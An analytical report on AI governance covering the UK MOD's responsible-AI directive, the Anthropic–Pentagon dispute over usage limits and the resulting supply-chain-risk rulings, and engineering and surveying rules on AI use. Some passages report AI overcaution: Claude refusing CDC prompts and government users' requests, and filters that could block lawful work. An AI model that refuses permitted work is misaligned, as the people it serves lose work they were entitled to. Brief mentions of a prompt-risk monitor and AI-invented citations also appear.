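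However, the directive doesn't specify what a statement must contain or who should audit the evidence. The Navy's statement covers all its AI, so a poor monitoring record for one tool might never appear in it. The Second Permanent Under Secretary has the authority to act on a bad statement, but also approves the riskiest systems and may be reluctant to find fault with them afterwards. An auditor from outside the chain of approval could choose a few systems from each statement and trace them to their test records.

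### What the first statements showed

The MOD published its review of the first statements in October 2025 and concluded that implementation was at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had dedicated AI centres or had built the directive into their existing assurance processes. Some had working-level Responsible AI officers, an arrangement the MOD considered successful because the officers could report incidents and pass concerns up to the RAISO.

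If "over half" refers to all 17 organisations, at least nine had guidance and training and up to eight did not. Some of those eight may have had little need for them, because a minority of organisations reported that they weren't yet using AI. But the directive requires appropriate training and supervision until staff are competent, so any organisation that used AI without providing them was breaking the rule. The review doesn't show whether any did.

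The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs. That may work for a few projects, but someone with a full-time job elsewhere can't examine the evidence for dozens of systems. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had reason to expect this problem. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) warn that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets have to allow for training, skills and technical assurance.

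The organisations also reported that contract terms were inconsistent and that suppliers varied in ability. The MOD warned that this could lead to duplicated work, particularly where an organisation knew too little about AI to hold its suppliers to a high standard.

The MOD reviewed itself by summarising its organisations' accounts of their own progress, whereas GAO audited the Pentagon from outside. The MOD's admission of staff shortages makes the review more credible, but readers cannot check some of its favourable conclusions. For example, it found that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" without publishing how many AI systems the MOD had, how they were rated, or whether anyone had refused or halted one. The closing summary refers to the report's recommendations, but the report does not list them.

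A second review would show whether the staff shortage had eased, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026. The MOD also committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but the November 2024 version still seems to be current.

### Criticism and scrutiny in 2026

The directive applies to suppliers only through their contracts. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a serious gap there, because the duties to monitor AI and assure it after changes have not yet become concrete contract terms. The MOD's standard conditions on intellectual property were designed for patents, designs and technical documents, not training data or model weights (the numbers that a model learns). If the contract for the recognition tool gave the Navy no right to the training data,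 its engineers might be unable to find out why harpoons confused the model.

A 2025 inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee, cited by CSIS, also raised the shortage of expertise, finding that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. Since April 2026 the MOD has had a three-month fast track for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years. Faster buying suits technology that changes every few months, but leaves buyers less time to find weaknesses in a supplier's evidence. The MOD has begun training its commercial staff in "How to buy AI", and CSIS wants it to extend this training across the procurement workforce, with certificates and refresher courses.

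*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and the practical challenges of meeting them. It points to a need for better assurance methods. This need is separate from a shortage of staff, because even a good engineer can't demonstrate "appropriate" confidence if nobody has agreed how to measure it.

Critics also doubt the MOD's promise of human control. Its policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In *Killing By Code*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The MOD says in the directive that it can't publish a list of acceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system works, not what it does. Each project must produce a statement of human involvement, which could supply the missing detail. But the public can't read these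 statements, so the group is right that outsiders can't tell how the policy works in practice.

According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. But a person may have little real control even over a tool that only makes suggestions. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A single desk staffed around the clock would have about 29 seconds for each. In that time, an analyst could perhaps confirm that a picture shows a boat, but would struggle to check where it came from and who was on board.

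Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. The directive already makes testing compulsory, so it would be more useful to demand minimum tests that a team can't remove by tailoring, with results published where secrecy allows. The MOD has a pilot facility, the AI Model Arena, that tests models in realistic missions and under attack. CSIS reports that the facility is not permanently established and has no defined way to feed its results into monitoring after purchase.

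Cole and Wilkinson also describe an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. If the Navy used such data for its recognition tool, its RAISO would have to be satisfied that the data met British policy, and someone would have to document where it came from. That may be difficult for images that soldiers collected during a war.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The main source of outside challenge to the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has been its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021. In December 2025 the panel's members included an executive of the arms maker BAE Systems and a co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, according to the MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory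 Panel Minutes* (2025). The panel could question a policy, but the MOD states that the panel has no decision-making authority.

The directive requires documents and images that staff produce with AI to carry a clear statement that they used it, but the MOD may not be checking even this simple duty. In November 2026, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This isn't necessarily a breach, because low-risk office tools are exempt and the directive doesn't require a central register. But without a register, the MOD would have to search its documents one by one to find policies written with AI's help, and it would miss any that staff had failed to label.

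## A supplier's limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The MOD's directive applies to AI suppliers only through their contracts. Contracts can also restrict the customer, because AI suppliers commonly sell their models with a usage policy that states what customers may not do with them. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disputed two prohibitions in such a policy. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts, with each side winning in one so far.

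### How a usage policy binds a customer

A supplier can enforce its policy by contract, by cutting off customers' access, or by training the model to refuse. Suppose an engineering firm uses a chatbot that runs on the supplier's servers, and the policy bans work on explosives. If an employee asks for help with a detonator, the model will probably refuse. The supplier's monitoring software may also flag the request, and the supplier can close the account the same day. The firm has also broken its contract, but the supplier will rarely need to sue because closing the account is much quicker.

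Much less of this works on a classified military network. Since March 2025, DoD has used a special version of the model, Claude Gov, through contractors' platforms. Under the arrangement described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands the model to DoD or to a main contractor and then has no access to it, so the company can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

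| Means | On the supplier's own servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can compare the customer's use with the terms | The terms still apply, but the supplier learns of a breach only if somebody reports it |
| Ending access | The supplier closes the account | The supplier can end the contract and withhold later models, but the installed model keeps running |
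| Trained refusals | The model refuses some requests, and the supplier can adjust this in later versions | The model refuses the same requests until the customer replaces it |

Trained refusals don't depend on the supplier knowing what the customer is doing, but they are crude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to fix the problem. Refusals are also based only on the request, which may not show how the output will be used. A request to rank 500 photographs by how likely they are to show a tank doesn't reveal whether an analyst will check the list or a drone will fire at the top entry. DoD and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so they can reject one that refuses too much.

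Contract terms are separate from a model's refusals. The District Court called the policy for military users "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. DoD could therefore have negotiated the prohibitions away without changing how Claude behaved, and Claude could still have refused tasks the contract allowed.

### From the contract to the refusal

In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials can approve an autonomous weapon.

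The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform. DoD wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 made the request a general rule. It instructed DoD to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, in a subsection whose title favoured "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". The memo is an order to DoD staff, so a supplier has no obligation under it until it signs such a contract. But it left DoD's negotiators very little room to accept Anthropic's two prohibitions.

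DoD also objected to how Anthropic might apply its limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described an exception process at a December 2025 meeting, under which DoD would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. An enforceable rule needs a route for exceptions, but a commander under attack can't wait for a private company's approval. The two sides could have agreed on a list of emergencies in advance.

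The other complaint concerned an exchange between Anthropic and Palantir, a defence contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei, its chief executive, told DoD that the company had no objection to that use. Since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could find out. A supplier that enforces its policy by questioning contractors may alarm the customer even if it finds no breach.

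Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as DoD. Hegseth then announced the designation and ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different statute. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

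### Two statutes and two courts

The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words, and much of the litigation depends on the difference.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713 of Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
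| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Free speech (First Amendment) | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The government acted because of a contract term, not speech |
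| Fair procedure (Fifth Amendment) | DoD should have given notice first | Notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction on 26 March. She left the DoD free to choose another supplier, and wrote that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon*. The government appealed on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

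Lin's August judgment went further and struck down the designation under section 3252. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the judgment also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. On the designation, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that DoD had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, without considering any. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

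DoD's case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. It argued instead that future versions might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that DoD tests each version and decides when to install it.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined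 by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that DoD had "ample support" for seeing a risk. They pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

The majority decided that a company could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that DoD has to keep replacing its models and Anthropic shapes each new one. They also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

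Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion through deception. On that reading, the law would not apply to an honest supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

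The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They conflict on free speech, where both courts had to decide why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet DoD gave it a large contract and took no action until the company rejected the clause. Lin answered that the usage restrictions were just as old, and that DoD raised the supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

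Timing alone can't settle this, because Amodei's public statement was also his final refusal. Michael's memo is better evidence, but he gives both reasons in it, complaining of terms that constrained DoD beyond the law and of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Henderson didn't rule on the free-speech question because she had already concluded that the statute didn't authorise the designation.

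On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. That court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment.

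### What the label means for contractors

The surviving designation bars both DoD and its contractors from putting Claude in DoD's information systems. It is less clear whether a contractor may still use Claude as an engineering tool. In March, government lawyers said the designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. It would not affect the contractor's commercial work either, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. But Lin later struck down that designation, so a contractor can't safely assume the same applies to the one still in force.

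If a firm uses Claude to write control code for a military vehicle, the Pentagon's software instruction requires the code's evidence package to list the models the developers used, so DoD would know about it. The firm should ask its contracting officer for a written answer on whether it may use Claude before starting work, because removing AI-written code from a finished controller could mean repeating most of its tests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and adds to contractors' uncertainty. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

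### Should a supplier set limits on military use?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. AFPI, the think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

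A further, practical concern is that if five suppliers set different limits, an officer who combines their models in one system may not know which tasks it will refuse. According to Reuters, Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Testing reduces this danger but can't remove it, because testers can't try every request that might come up in a war. Deleting the two prohibitions from the contract wouldn't have removed it either, because refusals come from training.

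Anthropic accepted that DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a company may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. It restricted the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably and a mistake could be grave. It also restricted surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

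The argument about weapons depends on how reliable the model is, which can be tested. A supplier knows a good deal about how its model fails, so DoD should take seriously a warning that the model is unreliable, but it could also run its own trials. If a later model identified targets more reliably than trained soldiers in realistic tests, a ban based on reliability would be much harder to justify. Better test results would not answer the argument about surveillance, because a perfectly accurate system could still be used to watch millions of people. Congress is the right body to close gaps in surveillance law, but until it does, a company that objects can only refuse to take part.

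Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends on how easily the customer can switch suppliers. A lorry maker that states a weight limit doesn't control the army's logistics if the army can buy a bigger lorry elsewhere, but the limit would matter far more if the army had only one maker and was already at war. The Pentagon's position was mixed. Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had "many other vendors", yet he also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and DoD gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

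The argument from democracy is a good reason for DoD to reject a contract whose terms it dislikes, but it doesn't by itself justify labelling the supplier a security risk. To justify the label, DoD needed to show that ending its own contract wouldn't be enough, and it argued that Claude could still enter military systems through subcontractors. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle subcontractors, and that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem. Soon after the designation, Lawfare accepted that Claude posed some concerning reliability problems as a supply but argued that the designation exceeded what the statute authorises.

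### What other suppliers' limits are worth

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. His opinion isn't independent evidence, because he runs a competitor and wrote the memo the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. However, employees of two Anthropic competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities.

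Under Hegseth's memo, all new DoD contracts for AI services should contain the "any lawful use" wording. A supplier can still try to add limits alongside it, but some limits would add very little. The terms below are illustrations, not quotations from any contract, including OpenAI's.

| Limit | What DoD could still do | How far the supplier could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| DoD will obey the law | Anything lawful | It gains a contractual claim, but DoD has no new duty |
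| DoD will follow its policy on autonomous weapons | Change the policy or waive the review | Weakly, unless the contract fixes the version that applies |
| A filter blocks certain requests | Use another model, or split the task into harmless-looking parts | Well if the supplier runs the filter, poorly if DoD runs it on a classified network |
| DoD will not use the model in autonomous weapons | Other lawful uses | By ending the contract, if it ever learns of a breach |

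An outright prohibition like the last one contradicts "any lawful use" unless the contract makes clear which term prevails. A filter can cause the same conflict by blocking a lawful request. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", a supplier whose filter did this might risk the same designation as Anthropic, however good its intentions. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated as well. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to state limits that DoD is unlikely to test.

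DoD has meanwhile been strengthening its own position in these contracts. A memo of 20 October 2026 gives DoD buyers standard clauses for enforcing Trump's requirement that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers must get enough information from a supplier to judge whether its model complies. Anthropic had no comparable information about whether DoD was complying with Anthropic's usage policy.

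A supplier doesn't need to see secret operations to get that information. A contract could include a term like this:

> The manager of each weapons programme ensures that the model is used in attacks only on targets an operator has selected. The programme keeps the model's prompts and outputs for two years. Each quarter the inspector general's staff check 100 uses at random and tell the supplier how many broke this rule. After a breach, the supplier may withhold new models until the programme has ended the use that broke the rule. In an emergency the Secretary may suspend the rule in writing for up to 14 days.

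The numbers are invented. Commanders would not have to phone the supplier, and the installed model would keep running during any dispute. This partly addresses the Pentagon's worry about failures during an operation. The checks would still miss any use that a programme failed to log. DoD would have to make an exception to the January memo before it could sign, because this term would forbid autonomous weapons that pass senior review, even though such weapons can be lawful.

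## Licensed engineers and surveyors: rules backed by professional discipline

Unlike the binding rules of the Pentagon and the MOD, professional licensing sets penalties for individuals who break its rules. In the United States and Canada, an engineer puts her seal (a personal stamp or its digital equivalent) on the drawings and reports she takes responsibility for, and a licensing board can take away her right to use it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Disciplinary action* allows the state's board to punish gross negligence, incompetence or misconduct by reprimanding an engineer, suspending or revoking her licence, or making her retake an examination. An engineer whose firm dismisses her can look for work elsewhere, but one who loses her licence can't seal drawings for any employer in the state.

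Surveyors who value property, inspect buildings or manage construction costs often belong to the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which has members around the world and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its mandatory standard on AI took effect in March 2026, whereas most engineering boards have issued guidance on how their existing rules apply to AI.

### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is the direct control and personal supervision an engineer must exercise over work she seals. The rules of professional conduct in the North Carolina Administrative Code forbid her to seal a document without it. When she delegates work, she must also:

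- review the work while it develops, with the authority to change or reject it
- know its scope, limitations and special requirements
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions
- accept full responsibility for the result.

The engineer bears the burden of proof and has to keep calculations, drawings and other records that show her control of the work. If the board asks about a drawing and she has no records for it, that counts against her.

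Before 2024, an engineer could exercise responsible charge only over employees. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, the board's lawyer, Tripp (2024), explains that engineers can now supervise subcontractors too. He also reprints a former board member's ten-question test, which covers whether the engineer set the criteria for the work, stayed involved from start to finish, knew the methods of the people doing it, and trained them. An engineer can easily set the criteria for an AI tool's work, but she probably didn't train the tool and may know very little about its methods.

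In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied the concept to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The guidelines mix "shall" and "should", and their wording is a poor guide to what the board can punish:

| What the engineer has to do | In the guidelines | In the binding rule |
|---|---|---|
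| Review and direct the work as it develops | "Should" | "Shall" |
| Be able to answer questions about engineering decisions | "Should" | "Shall" |
| Be able to reproduce the AI's output without AI | "Shall" | Not mentioned |

An engineer could therefore lose her licence for never reviewing the work as it develops, even though the guidelines only recommend such a review. To discipline an engineer who can't reproduce an output, the board would have to argue that she lacked the knowledge and control the rule requires.

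The meaning of "reproduce" is also unclear. Suppose an AI tool compares 10,000 layouts for a steel roof truss and proposes one. The engineer can calculate by hand whether that truss will carry the snow load, but she can't repeat the search. The requirement is sensible, and resembles the lifting-equipment firm's recalculation, if checking the strength is enough, but there is little point in using the tool if she has to arrive at the same truss herself.

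In 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a position statement under which licensees must check AI outputs independently before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement but notes that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. Its requirements are therefore advisory in Idaho unless an existing rule already imposes them.

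### What Canadian regulators expect engineers to document

Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) explains how engineers in British Columbia can meet the regulator's existing bylaws when using AI. The bylaws require a documented risk assessment, documented checks, direct supervision of delegated work, and an independent review of high-risk work by another professional. Engineers must also keep project records for at least ten years. An engineer who uses AI may need, for example, to note the tool's make and version, run test cases through it and record the results. If the tool keeps learning, she may have to validate its output at every use. She may not need a record if AI only improved the grammar of a report she then reviewed, but she does if it produced results or influenced design decisions.

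Professional Engineers Ontario adopted this advice as a guideline in 2025 and told its engineers to follow Ontario's statutes where the text cites British Columbia's. The adoption did not make the ten-year rule, for example, binding in Ontario.

Alberta took a simpler approach. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. This is easy to remember, but a few successful tests prove less about an AI tool than about a calculator. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, whereas British Columbia's advice warns that some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs, and that a small change in the input can sometimes change the output a lot.

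PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, is the most specific about what an engineer will have to show if someone complains. For a model her firm built, she needs evidence of where the data came from, how she verified the data and outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. Developers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data, so for these she has to show that she looked into the vendor, that the tool suited the task, and that she checked its output more thoroughly to compensate. If the tool retrieved documents, she also has to record and assess them.

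PEGNL warns that failing to follow its guidelines "could lead to discipline" and that an engineer can't use software as a defence. The text is still a guideline, and PEGNL's complaints committee would have to find conduct deserving of sanction under the province's Engineers and Geoscientists Act. But an engineer who ignored the guideline would struggle to argue that she didn't know what the committee expected.

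### The engineer who used AI for a report and a design

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) can't revoke a licence, but its Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the NSPE code of ethics applies to particular cases. One opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for modifying the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired.

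Engineer A put the client's information into an AI tool to draft the report, then checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, changed some wording, and sealed the draft. For the plans, Engineer A used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool that was new to the market and gave its output only a cursory review. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

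The board considered three questions:

- **Was it ethical to use AI for the report?** Partly. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.
- **Was it ethical to use AI for the plans?** Using the tool was not unethical in itself. However, Engineer A failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing the plans and giving them to the client, and this was unethical.
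- **Did Engineer A have to disclose the use of AI?** No, unless the contract required it. The board still advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The board compared AI to an engineering intern. An engineer should give an intern guidelines and constraints, question the intern's recommendations, and understand the results before accepting them. NSPE's definition of responsible charge also excludes an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them, so even a thorough final check of the plans might not have been enough.

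The board didn't explain why a check after drafting was enough for the report. The most likely reason is that the AI mostly supplied wording for the report, whereas in the plans it made engineering decisions, such as choosing dimensions. But a report can contain engineering decisions too. If the AI had decided which groundwater readings to discard as errors, checking the finished text against journal articles would not have revealed it.

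Its reasoning about confidentiality is also too broad. The board held that uploading the data to an open-source AI tool amounted to placing it in the public domain. But an engineer can run an open-source model on her own computer, so the data never leaves the office. A board investigating a similar complaint should find out where the data went and who could read it.

Whether engineers must disclose their use of AI depends on where they work. PEGNL's guideline requires them to tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable, so an engineer in Newfoundland could face a complaint for a nondisclosure that NSPE would accept.

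### The RICS standard, duty by duty

The RICS standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies worldwide to RICS members and the firms RICS regulates, except where it conflicts with local law. RICS uses "must" and "should" much as the MOD does, and a surveyor can meet a "should" with an alternative that is at least as good. All the working duties in this standard are "musts".

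Most of the duties apply when an AI output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. Suppose a surveyor inspects an old house for a buyer and uses an AI tool to find damaged slates in drone photographs of the roof. The standard gives a similar example, in which AI recommends which part of a building to investigate, so her use has a material impact. She must record that conclusion and her reasons. But a surveyor who decides that her use has no material impact doesn't have to record anything. That can leave auditors without the reasons they most need to see, which are those of people who thought the rules didn't apply to them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, requires programmes to document their exemptions.

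These are the main duties once the standard applies:

| Subject | What surveyors or firms must do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understand the basic types of AI, how they work and fail, and the risks of error, bias and data use |
| Choice of tool | Assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool, considering alternatives, likely errors and environmental impact |
| Register of systems | List each system, its purpose, when the firm first used it and when it will next review it |
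| Risk register | Record the likelihood, impact and treatment of each risk, and update the register at least quarterly |
| Policies | Define responsibilities, set out how human judgement interacts with AI, and plan training at least once a year |
| Suppliers | Ask in writing about training data, legal compliance, liability and other subjects, and record the answers and any practical tests |
| Reliability | Document a decision on whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose |
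| Clients | Explain in writing beforehand when and why the firm will use AI, and how to contest its use or seek redress |
| Confidential data | Upload it only with advance written consent from those affected and after reasonable steps to check the risk |

Some of these duties are easy to satisfy on paper. If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm only has to record the missing information as a risk, and can still buy the tool. A firm must tell clients how, "if at all", they can opt out of AI, so it can comply by telling them they can't. The rule on confidential data is much stricter, and Engineer A would have broken it.

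The decision on reliability is the most useful duty because it makes a named surveyor think about a particular output. It has to cover her assumptions, her concerns and the reasons for them, what could reduce them, and whether the output is fit for use. For the roof, it might read:

> The tool marked broken slates on the rear slope. I assumed that the photographs show the whole roof. The supplier would not tell us whether it had trained the tool on slate roofs, so the tool may have missed some damage. I therefore examined every slope through binoculars. The output is reliable enough for deciding where to inspect first, but not for concluding that the other slopes are sound.

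If the surveyor decides an output is too unreliable to use, she must tell the client in writing and give reasons. RICS explains in a note for clients that they can also ask to see the reliability decisions for the outputs the firm did use.

A firm that automates many outputs can check random samples instead of writing a decision on each one. The standard doesn't specify how many to check, and a small sample can miss errors. If 5% of a firm's automated valuations are wrong and it checks 20 at random each month, rather than 60 as in the brake tool's test, it has a 36% chance of seeing no errors that month.

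### How a breach comes to light

Boards depend heavily on complaints. In North Carolina, the Administrative Code's *Improper Practice by a Licensee* lets anyone bring charges against a licensee, and licensees must report suspected violations by others. *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the state's board (Evans, 2026), counts 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year. The public brought 40%, engineers 17%, surveyors 16%, the board itself 12% and local inspections departments 3%. About 107 cases concerned licensed people or firms, or roughly one for every 390 licensees.

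Professional discipline works best for mistakes that someone can see. Engineer A's client noticed that safety features were missing from the plans. A homeowner may notice a sagging floor, but she can't tell that an engineer sealed an AI-written calculation without reading it. An error in that calculation may stay hidden for years if the floor never carries its full load. Boards could find such cases earlier by choosing sealed documents at random and asking for the records behind them. PEGNL requires firms to audit their AI systems regularly, which helps, but a firm has less reason than a regulator to look for breaches by the firm.

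Negligence claims are another way to hold surveyors to the RICS standard. In *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the standard to supply benchmarks for judging surveyors' conduct in these claims. If the surveyor misses a leak in the roof, the buyer's lawyer can ask for her written decision on the AI tool's reliability. If she never wrote one, she has broken a mandatory requirement, although the buyer would still have to show that her carelessness caused a loss. CMS also suggests that insurers consider how the standard affects their risk assessments, cover and claims investigations. An insurer could ask for a firm's AI register before renewing its policy and discover that the register is missing before any client suffers a loss.

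Courts find some misuse themselves. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert's report because it cited academic articles that AI had invented, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

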